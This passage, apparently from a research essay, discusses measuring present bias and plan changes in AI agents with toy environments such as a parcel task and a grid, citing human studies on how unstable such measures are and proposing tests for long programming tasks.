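Many toy environments have no shocks, and the same thing happens with the parcel. Suppose b = 1.5 and each step lasts a quarter of a day. The sophisticated agent sends the parcel immediately if the deadline is eight days away, but waits 1.75 days if the deadline is a quarter of a day earlier. As the steps get shorter, the wait after such a small change approaches two days. A designer should therefore vary both the step length and the deadline, and add a little randomness, before treating a path as typical of sophisticated agents.

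For people, time steps of a day or less are defensible. Maxted cites one estimate that "now" lasts about two hours and another study in which almost all the extra discounting occurred within a week. The right step for a language model is less clear, because its present might be a reply, a tool call or a simulated day.

### From a small grid to long tasks

An agent may pass a test on the finely tuned shop map despite having a strong bias, or fail it but rarely meet a similar temptation elsewhere. To predict behavior in long, open-ended work, a researcher needs evidence that the bias carries over.

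Evidence from people gives little reason to assume that time inconsistency measured in one task will appear to the same degree in other tasks or on other occasions. In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found very little time inconsistency in choices about money but considerably more present bias in choices about effort. Strack and Taubinsky cite a food study that measured people's tendency to switch to unhealthier options on two occasions. The correlation between the two measurements was 0.2 to 0.33, so stable differences between people explained 4% to 11% of the variation. In the data on effort, such differences explained at most 2%.

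This instability limits how well the measures can predict anything else. If random errors are independent, a measure that correlates 0.33 with its own repetition can't correlate above about 0.57 with any other measure. The average of ten repetitions would correlate about 0.83 with the average of another ten. Repeating a test this often is difficult with people but easy with a language model, because a researcher can restart it as often as necessary.

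Repeating the test makes the measurement more precise, but the agent may still behave differently in another setting. In the marshmallow benchmark, removing the age and appetite from the prompt made almost every agent wait. A researcher should therefore vary the wording, the rewards and the story before moving on to longer tasks.

Changes of plan are also harder to interpret in long tasks than in toy environments, because the agent keeps learning. During a week of programming, most of them may be sensible responses to what it has learned. A better test would place one fixed job inside the longer project, with a known amount of work, a known reward and a small penalty for each day of delay. The researcher would record when each agent planned to do the job and when it did it. If the agents that broke the most plans on the grid didn't also break more plans on this job, after allowing for differences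 in skill and timekeeping, the grid would be a poor guide to longer work.
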